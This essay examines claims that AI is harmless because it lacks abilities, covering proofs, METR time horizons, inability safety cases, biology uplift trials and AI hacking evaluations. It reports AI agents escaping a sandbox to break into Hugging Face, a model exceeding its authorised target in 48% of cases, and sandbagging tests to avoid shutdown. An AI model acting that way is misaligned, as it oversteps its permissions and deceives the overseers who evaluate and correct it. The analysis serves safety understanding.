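There was already strong evidence against the claim that models cannot reason when Sacks wrote his post. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Each solved five of the six problems, writing proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. The problems were new, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Weeks earlier, people had cited failures at a children's puzzle as evidence that such models were a dead end.

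On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours. They proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result that needs no outside force. The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that tightly limits how irregular the distribution of prime numbers can be (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

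Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The determinant and the permanent are two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, and their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly, but the proofs show that calculating the permanent using only addition and multiplication takes a number of operations that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

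Alpöge's proof consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A single invalid step would have made the check fail, and the proof passed. If language models must go wrong after a few hundred steps, the obvious explanation for this success is that Lean catches their errors. The models therefore relied on a checker and a person, much as the 20-disk solution relied on voting. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Olympiad models had no such checker, but their proofs were only a few pages long.

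A critic can still say that this is not real reasoning. If "real" refers to something inside the machine, the critic is repeating Searle's claim, which sets no limit on what the machine can do. As a claim about performance, "language models cannot reason" is false. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did fail at eight disks in the Apple study, and no later theorem changes that. The mistake was to assume that a system must be able to do long, exact bookkeeping before it can solve hard problems.

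The proofs are limited evidence of judgement outside mathematics, because a checker lets a system fail many times with little consequence. A system whose ideas are wrong 999 times in 1,000 still has a 99% chance of finding a right one in 5,000 tries, provided the checker reliably rejects the wrong ones. A system trying to win a negotiation, or to keep people from switching it off, gets few attempts, and the first failure may alert its opponents. Finding flaws in software is closer to mathematics, because a system can often test an attack in private.

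Mathematicians also start with an exact statement of what they want to prove. Even then, Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean checks only whether the steps follow, and that experts must confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they meant. They can do this for the Riemann hypothesis because its statement is short. For a task such as "run this hospital well", defining success is a large part of the work, and a system that is brilliant at proofs could be poor at it.

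*AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". People accept the result without being able to follow it because they trust the checker. If AI systems produce business plans or military advice that is equally hard to follow, there will be no checker to rely on.

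### What Sacks argued in 2026

In January 2026, Sacks warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race. Fortune (2026) reports that he equated calls for more safety infrastructure with deliberately giving up the race. This argument doesn't depend on any limit to what AI can do. If anything, it is stronger without such a limit, because winning matters more if AI is powerful. It also doesn't settle how dangerous AI is, since a country can be right to hurry and still be running a serious risk.

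On September 29, three weeks after the Navier–Stokes result, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. An executive order issued the same day adopted "Super Intelligence" as the government's name for AI in general. The name is an odd choice for an administration whose adviser, a year earlier, had called talk of imminent AGI harmful, though it is not a finding about what AI can do.

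The accord fits Sacks's preference for light regulation. The vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*), and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the administration was also considering making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Independent audits are useful for safety only if a model might do something harmful that its maker would miss. They can also calm the public, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed at the signing that people need to be confident the technology works as intended.

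## The claim that AI does not act on its own

A system that can prove theorems might still be harmless if it does nothing until someone asks. Etzioni made this argument when he compared AI to a calculator. Progress in planning and reasoning does not refute this argument, because a very capable system can still be a tool.

"AI does not act on its own" can mean three things:

1. AI has no desires of its own. Whatever it aims at, people or their training methods put there.
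2. AI does not start tasks unbidden. It waits for an instruction.
3. AI cannot carry a long task through without help. It gets stuck or loses track, and a person has to step in.

Only the statement about long tasks describes a limit on performance. The statement about desires, like Searle's, concerns what goes on inside the machine. The statement about starting tasks describes how people have set AI up, and they can set it up differently. A few lines of ordinary software will send a model the same instruction every morning. Under a standing order such as "keep the website running", the system also decides when there is work to do. A person gave the order, but perhaps months earlier and without knowing what the work would be.

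### From a harmless goal to a harmful step

Suppose someone asks an agent to get a table on Friday at a restaurant that is fully booked. The instruction specifies the result but not the method. The agent could join the waiting list or keep checking for cancellations. It could also pose as another guest and cancel that guest's booking. If it considered only how likely each method was to get the table, it might well choose the last. It would not need to want anything for itself, and it would have done nothing until asked.

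Developers train models not to do this, but the training may hold on easy tasks and fail on hard ones. An agent might break a rule only if doing so raises its chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. On an easy task where honest methods work 90% of the time and cheating works 95%, it would stay honest. On a very hard task where those figures are 1% and 50%, it would cheat. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why good behaviour on everyday requests may be poor evidence of how a model will behave when honest methods are unlikely to work.

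The power-seeking argument applies the same reasoning to longer tasks, where getting money and staying switched on are useful intermediate steps. Unlike a hammer, an agent chooses many intermediate steps, so the fact that it has no desires and waits for instructions does not show that it is safe. The limit on long tasks would be more reassuring, since an agent that loses track of its task after five steps is unlikely to complete a harmful plan of fifty.

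### Agents that went in circles

In the spring of 2023, AI's limited ability to act on its own was obvious. Auto-GPT, a free program released that March, had GPT-4 break a goal into smaller tasks, carry them out with web searches and files, and use the results to decide what to do next. It drew enormous interest, but users found that it repeated searches, lost track of what it had finished and ran up bills without getting much done. In April someone gave a version called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted about them on Twitter, but got no further.

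ChaosGPT had no desires of its own and did nothing until it was instructed, but neither fact protected anyone, because a person gave it a terrible goal. It was harmless because it was bad at pursuing that goal.

Two years later, agents were still unreliable at fairly simple office work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) attributed this less to a lack of skill at single steps than to trouble stringing many steps together. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had by then found a way to measure the problem.

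### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the system runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then gets six attempts at the same task, and a program scores each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a long task has to be a single connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complicated system can be a long task when each repair exposes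 a new fault.

METR then fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the agent's chance of success is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%. For GPT-5, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at the 50% level and only 25 minutes at the 80% level, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted. Those two figures make *k* about 0.8, and the curve then predicts success on roughly one in four tasks that take a person eight hours.

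*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler curve, in which an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute of a task. This is close to LeCun's formula for accumulating errors. Under the simpler curve, GPT-5's 80% horizon would be 44 minutes and its success rate on eight-hour tasks would be 9%. On METR's curve, GPT-5 fails more often on short tasks and less often on long ones than the simpler curve predicts. One reason may be that its failures depend heavily on the task. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. A constant risk per minute would have spread the failures more evenly.

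### From four minutes to a work week

GPT-4, the model behind Auto-GPT, had a 50% horizon of about four minutes. GPT-5 passed two hours in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and its successor, released ten weeks later, at about twelve. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought that guess was much too low.

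In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with results from a new set of tasks, many of them longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task leading models can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had estimated that this length had doubled every seven months since 2019.

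The individual figures are rough. The twelve-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on the older set of tasks, and the human completion times in the new set are mostly estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the older data and found that a systematic error in the human times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 or 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is much better established than any single estimate.

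Equal percentage increases in time horizon may not represent equal progress, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking a person anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 less impressive than it looked. The same discount does not apply to progress since then, because the leading models' horizons are now far above 30 minutes.

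### Where agents still need help

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained programming problems with a clear test of success. One of the method's creators, writing for METR (2026), reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen and clicking, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

Agents also do worse at ordinary work. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours on real research, compared with a work week on METR's tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running models for users.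 In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

The difference is larger when the bar is an 80% success rate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 times higher than OpenAI's internal data and 41 times higher than Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the extrapolations must have predicted about nine hours and six hours. Naam is right that anyone planning to delegate work to AI should care about such figures. But an 80% horizon is very sensitive to bad tasks. If one in four of the tasks that researchers delegate is impossible for anybody, no agent can reach 80% at any task length.

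Judgement is another weak point. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that the best design was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

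So the claim that AI cannot complete a long task without help is false for many programming tasks but still largely true for work that requires judgement or has no clear measure of success. The danger depends partly on which kind of work a harmful task involves. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks once determined the time horizons of the leading models, and that most of those tasks were in cybersecurity and machine learning, which AI companies train their models to do. That is a good objection to treating METR's chart as a measure of general ability, but it is less reassuring about hacking, where an agent can usually tell whether it has succeeded.

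How reliable an agent must be also depends on its use. An employer has little use for an agent that fails half the time, but someone using one to break into computers may need it to succeed only once. A takeover would leave far less room for failure.

### Did the agents do as they were asked?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hardly anyone disputes this, but people disagree about whether the agents were acting on their own.

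LeCun thinks the agents were not acting on their own. He told Forlini that they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". Others agree that the engineering was poor. Stephen Casper of Harvard, quoted by Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, thought the test was neither well contained nor well monitored. Better engineering could probably have prevented the break-in. But a leaky sandbox matters only if the agent inside is capable of getting out, and Auto-GPT would very likely have got stuck repeating itself in the same sandbox. LeCun's explanation is compatible with the claims about desires and about starting tasks, but in offering it he gives up the claim that agents cannot get far without help and relies on containment instead.

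"What they've been asked to do" is also ambiguous. The agents pursued the goal OpenAI had set, but OpenAI had not asked them to hack another company. In the restaurant example, the customer asked for a table, but not for anyone's booking to disappear.

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the system had "not gone rogue" and that its way out was "to cheat, basically". The agents were taking a test, and they went looking for the answers. Woodward's description fits the evidence better than talk of rebellion. A student who breaks into the examiner's office to get better marks has no quarrel with the school, but the school still has a problem, and a bigger one if the student is good at breaking in. Woodward was also struck by how persistently the agents pursued their objective into a live system.

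Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, uses the word "rogue" to mean that the agents went far beyond what OpenAI intended, without suggesting that they had developed malicious goals. He points out that hacking a company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to complete the task. On this reading, a person started the task but nobody chose the harmful steps. The UN panel's finding of a misaligned goal is similar. OpenAI's statement also supports Hobbhahn more than LeCun. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it needed to strengthen its model's alignment as well as its protections and monitoring.

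Jerry Kaplan earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford. Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, paraphrases him as saying that chatbots are like a dog that can bark but can't bite, but that agents are different. Kaplan calls the fear that AI will come alive, resent its treatment and wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense", and would rather people worried about nearer risks such as cybersecurity.

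Kaplan's distinction is useful because a system that can only produce text needs a person to act on that text. But a person may do so, as happens when someone misuses a chatbot. An agent is also often the same model as the chatbot, connected to tools, so a developer can turn a chatbot into an agent in an afternoon. The uprising Kaplan dismisses depends on resentment, which the power-seeking argument does not require.

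| Reading of the break-in or of agents generally | AI has no desires of its own | AI starts nothing unbidden | AI cannot do long tasks without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun: the agents did as asked, and the engineering was poor | Keeps | Keeps | Gives up |
| Woodward: the system cheated and did not rebel | Keeps | Keeps | Gives up |
| Kaplan: chatbots cannot bite, agents are another matter | Keeps | Keeps | Gives up for agents |
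| Hobbhahn: the agents went far beyond what anyone intended | Keeps | Keeps for the task, gives up for the steps | Gives up |

None of the four has to assume that the agents wanted anything for themselves. LeCun and Hobbhahn disagree mainly about what to fix. If only the sandbox was at fault, OpenAI could build a better one and keep using the same model. If the way the model pursues goals was also at fault, the model might overstep again wherever people give it access to real systems, which most useful agents need.

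OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation, prompted by the break-in, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the agents, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time. That is far too often for the break-in to have been a freak event caused by one bad sandbox. GPT-6 Astra went beyond the target in 0% of cases, even though it is better at hacking and scored perfectly on a test of exploiting software flaws. Training can therefore change how a model pursues a goal without making it less capable. However, a score of 0% does not rule out rare failures. A model that passed 300 out of 300 cases could still have a true failure rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million such tasks.

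## Inability as a formal safety argument: biological weapons and hacking

Few of the critics in the earlier sections said what result would show that AI had the ability they thought it lacked. AI companies have to be more specific because they must regularly decide whether a new model is safe to release. Until 2025, their main reason for judging a model safe was that it was too weak to do serious harm. An inability argument is a documented case for safety based on this reason. It has the same premises as a capability-limit dismissal, but the developer has to support each one with evidence that others can check.

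The method comes from older industries, where a "safety case" is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers maintain a system's safety case from the start of development until decommissioning.

### The steps of the argument

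Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is like pointing out that the robber is an infant. Nobody needs to know whether the door is locked. For AI, the argument has to hold even with every safeguard removed, and it runs:

1. Testers work out how people, or the AI system itself, could cause a particular harm.
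2. They design proxy tasks, which are safe to run and which any system capable of the harm could also do.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks, even after its developers train it specifically to do them.
4. This training would have brought out the ability if the system had it.
5. The system will go on failing throughout the deployment window, the period that the argument covers.
6. The testers are about as good at finding harmful plans as the people who might misuse the system, or the system itself.

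The proxy tasks supply the linking premise. To assess whether terrorists could get weapon-making instructions from a chatbot, Clymer and colleagues suggest checking whether it can answer more than half of a set of questions on the subject. A system that can't answer basic questions presumably can't write a reliable guide, so failing the test can rule out this harm. Passing doesn't show that the system could write one, just as a person who passes a written driving test may be unable to drive.

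Showing that a system can't do something is harder than showing that it can, which takes only one success. When a system fails, a better prompt might have brought out the ability. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to do the proxy tasks themselves and train the system on those demonstrations. They also want a margin of safety, meaning that the system fails even at much easier versions of the tasks, in case someone adds a tool after release that makes it more capable. When the deployment window ends, the developer has to make the case again, as the operator of a nuclear plant has to renew its licence.

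Clymer and colleagues think an inability argument can be very strong for a weak system, such as GPT-2, but they rate its "scalability" as weak. A system able to do half the mental work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities as well. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly predicted that developers would begin with inability arguments and need other kinds of argument once their systems crossed the thresholds.

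### A template for hacking

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show what a developer would have to write down to argue that a model adds no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Some of them worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI).

They begin with "risk models", each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, someone without technical expertise uses AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Developers should test the easiest risk models, because a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The argument fails if the system raises the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next most skilled attacker.

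The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the contestant must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. To set the pass mark, the testers need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only web search. Without those figures, they could not judge whether a score of 40% indicated danger.

Developers can't test for kinds of attack that nobody has imagined, so Goemans and colleagues ask them to watch for new attacks after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and have a procedure for taking the system offline quickly. They also list ways the argument could fail. A developer in a hurry to release a model may choose tasks that the model does badly on, or may be reluctant to withdraw a profitable product. A developer that has published the model for anyone to download can't withdraw it at all.

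The template treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions give probabilities instead. This could make a large difference. If each of the six steps in Clymer and colleagues' argument is 95% likely to be true, and the steps are independent, the chance that all six are true is only 74%. The remaining 26% is not the chance of disaster, because a system can be harmless even if some of the steps are false.

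### Biological weapons: from "mild uplift" to "can't rule it out"

The first studies of AI and biological weapons were reassuring. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams to plan an attack, some using the internet and a language model and others using only the internet. Experts scored the plans, and the two sets were "statistically indistinguishable", as quoted in *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*. None of the plans was viable. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported that GPT-4 gave biology experts and students "at most a mild uplift" in the accuracy of their answers, too small to be conclusive.

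Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the same score differences might have been statistically significant with more participants. Neither study involved laboratory work, which some people found reassuring. According to DailyAI, LeCun had said in November 2023 that the lab work is what makes biological weapons hard to produce. This was a better argument than most capability-limit dismissals because it included a plausible linking premise, that making a weapon takes hands-on skill a chatbot can't supply.

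By 2025, results on the written tests were no longer reassuring. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. In RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that existing models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

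Under Anthropic's policy, a model crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education in obtaining, producing or deploying them, in the words of Anthropic's report. The policy required stronger safeguards for any model that had crossed the threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below it. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, did clearly better on some of the proxy tasks, and Anthropic released it with the stronger safeguards before determining whether it needed them. The safeguards included software that screens conversations for help with such weapons and more than 100 measures to prevent theft of the model. The company said it might remove some of them if further tests showed they were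 unnecessary.

In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision by saying that the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, only that it was close enough that "we can't rule it out". OpenAI took the same position in July, when it treated ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that could take actions for users, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating in August.

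People easily mistook these decisions for discoveries about what the models could do. Fortune (2025) wrote that the "High" rating meant ChatGPT Agent could give novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, which OpenAI had not said. Both companies had found that their tests no longer supported the conclusion that their models couldn't give such help. A critic who thinks AI is useless to terrorists could accept everything the companies reported, but would need other evidence for that view.

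### A trial with 153 novices

Better evidence came in February 2026 from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), which describes a randomised trial run by the research group Active Site. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts lab, attempting tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. They randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 with its screening software switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

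The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. The researchers had made assumptions about this number when planning the trial, and subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) had forecast it.

| Share completing all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
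| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

AI made no significant difference, though almost everyone had expected it to help a great deal. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who had used AI found it less useful by the end than in the second week, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped them.

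With only nine successes in all, though, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. Other measures favoured AI. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through. Combining data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold effect but only weak evidence against a twofold one.

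The result alone probably would not have let Anthropic rule out the harm in its threshold, which covers obtaining, producing and deploying a weapon. The trial covered part of producing one, and the researchers had supplied the lab and the materials and split the work into separate tasks. The result did give people who estimate the risk firmer evidence. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk converged after the forecasters saw the result and one another's estimates.

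The limit had already disappeared for biology problems that could be solved at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on such problems as novices with only the internet. Four of the problem sets also had scores from experts with only the internet, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

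The two studies together seem to support LeCun, since AI helped with the thinking and not with the lab work. But in November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found that the division was less clean. One of the core tasks required participants to choose the right components before starting, which took no manual skill. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with choosing correctly, and only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that manual skill was the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had also ordered wrong components, and that only 29 had gone on to use a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate among those 29 was 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied.

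The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so 41% could be too optimistic for an average novice. But some of what looked like a lack of practical skill came from the models' bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made those mistakes. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity experts rely too much on inexperience in the lab as protection. One result of the trial supports them, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to keep human cells alive and growing, a skill experts had thought could not be learned without a mentor.

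So the limit held for one group of people using mid-2025 models on one demanding sequence of lab tasks, though it had already failed for problems on a screen. Finding out whether it holds for the models of late 2026 would take another trial.

### Hacking: from beginner's exercises to a whole network

The limit held up much less well in hacking. AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models of early 2024 could barely complete beginner-level tasks, and no model could complete an expert-level one before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

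AISI had also built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a person. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of its ten attempts. It could not finish a second simulation, of an industrial system. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version had finished the second simulation in three of ten attempts and the first in six.

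Nobody could fill in Goemans and colleagues' template for a model like this, since it is far above the level of an apprentice. It might still be unable to break into a well-defended target. AISI could not say whether it would succeed against one, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. That July, agents did break into a real company, Hugging Face.

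The speed of the change affects how long any margin of safety lasts. Suppose the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks is *m* times shorter than the dangerous level and doubles every *d* months. New models will then reach the danger level after

T = d × log₂(m) months.

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. If *m* is 4, which is two doublings, the November estimate gives 16 months and the February estimate gives 9.4. A developer who scheduled a retest using the first figure would have run it more than six months late. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted, though AISI did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

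### How a measured limit can mislead

A model may fail a test because the testers did not elicit its full ability. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated network, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving when it reached that limit. With a much lower limit, it might have seemed unable to finish. In Zhang's study, the models often scored higher alone than the novices using them did, so the novices were not drawing on the models' full ability. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work.

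How much this matters depends on the attacker. Real novices may be as bad at using AI as the clumsy users in a test, in which case the test is accurate for them. Goemans and colleagues accept less thorough testing for unsophisticated attackers, but want the best available methods for a government, which might have private data to train a model on. A realistic test can also go out of date without any change in the model, as people learn to use the model better and build tools around it.

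Tests also become less useful as models improve. When models were worse than experts at written biology questions, a company could use a cheap test to show within days that a model clearly lacked dangerous ability. This stopped working once models overtook the experts. AISI said in April that simulations without defenders would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart, and GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on a test of exploiting software flaws shows only that its ability exceeds what the test can measure.

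Harder tests take longer. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR, and four new leading models came out while it was running. By the time the results appeared, the companies had already replaced the models tested. In METR's article, one of the trial's authors proposes that researchers run such trials about every six months and use them to check the quicker tests run in between. He acknowledges that this is only reasonable if the company can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result. It can't do that once people have downloaded the model.

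The most troubling possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, perhaps because a high score might lead its developer to shut it down. Training the model on demonstrations partly addresses this by pushing it towards the right answers, even if it would otherwise have avoided them. This may fail if the demonstrations are poor, and Clymer and colleagues worry that an advanced system might be able to resist the training. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues judged that the leading models were very unlikely to be capable of such deception, but that judgement is also a claim about what AI cannot do, and it is now two years old. They also thought sandbagging mattered less for misuse than for loss of control, where the system being tested is the potential adversary.

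### Scope, threshold and expiry date

The Active Site trial and LeCun's remark about lab work address the same limit. The remark has no stated scope, so it could apply to a lone amateur or a team of virologists, and to the chatbots of 2023 or any that will ever exist. The trial supports a narrower claim, that the models of mid-2025 did not significantly increase the share of novices who completed three particular tasks in eight weeks. Readers can check this claim and see that it does not cover the models of 2026.

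The threshold matters because it settles in advance what would show a claim of inability to be wrong. Anthropic had written down what level of help would be too much, and what it would do if it could not show that a model was below that level. When Claude Opus 4 came too close for Anthropic to show this, the company had to add safeguards or publicly change its policy, and could not dismiss the result by saying that answering virology questions isn't real understanding.

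If a developer claims only that a model is harmless until the next test, a bad result in that test does not show that the claim was wrong. AISI was right that no model could do its expert tasks before April 2025, even though Mythos Preview succeeded a year later. That success would have refuted a claim that AI would never do them.

An inability argument can be precise and still leave out a lot. The thresholds for biology were mostly about novices, but Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which trained scientists had used Claude for research that worried the company. A trial with 153 beginners doesn't measure how much AI helps people like them. In its article, METR calls for studies of how much AI helps experts. It expects these to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and nobody has an agreed way to score research that has not been done before.

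## What critics said after the limit fell

AI companies had written rules to follow when tests stopped showing that their models were too weak to be dangerous. Most people who dismiss AI risk because of something AI can't do have no such rules. If AI later does that thing, they can name another limit, redefine the first, give a reason for low risk that doesn't depend on missing abilities, or decide that the danger is greater than they thought.

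| Limit cited | Who and when | What happened to it | Ground for low risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is too distant | Ng, 2015; Etzioni, 2016 | Still open, though one of Etzioni's four warning signs has appeared | Etzioni: AI is a tool with little autonomy. Ng: companies stoke fear to get rules that suit them |
| Machines understand nothing | Searle, 2014; Bender and colleagues, 2021 | Untestable as a claim about minds; a related prediction about useless advice failed | Bender and Hanna: talk of extinction makes AI companies look powerful |
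| Language models cannot plan | LeCun, 2023 | Failed for puzzles with fixed rules | LeCun: machines that plan can have guardrails |
| Language models cannot reason | Commentators on the Apple study, June 2025 | Failed in mathematics, from July 2025 | None as such; Sacks argued that too much caution would lose the AI race |
| AI does not act on its own | Etzioni, 2014 and 2023 | Failed for long programming tasks | LeCun: the Hugging Face break-in was preventable |
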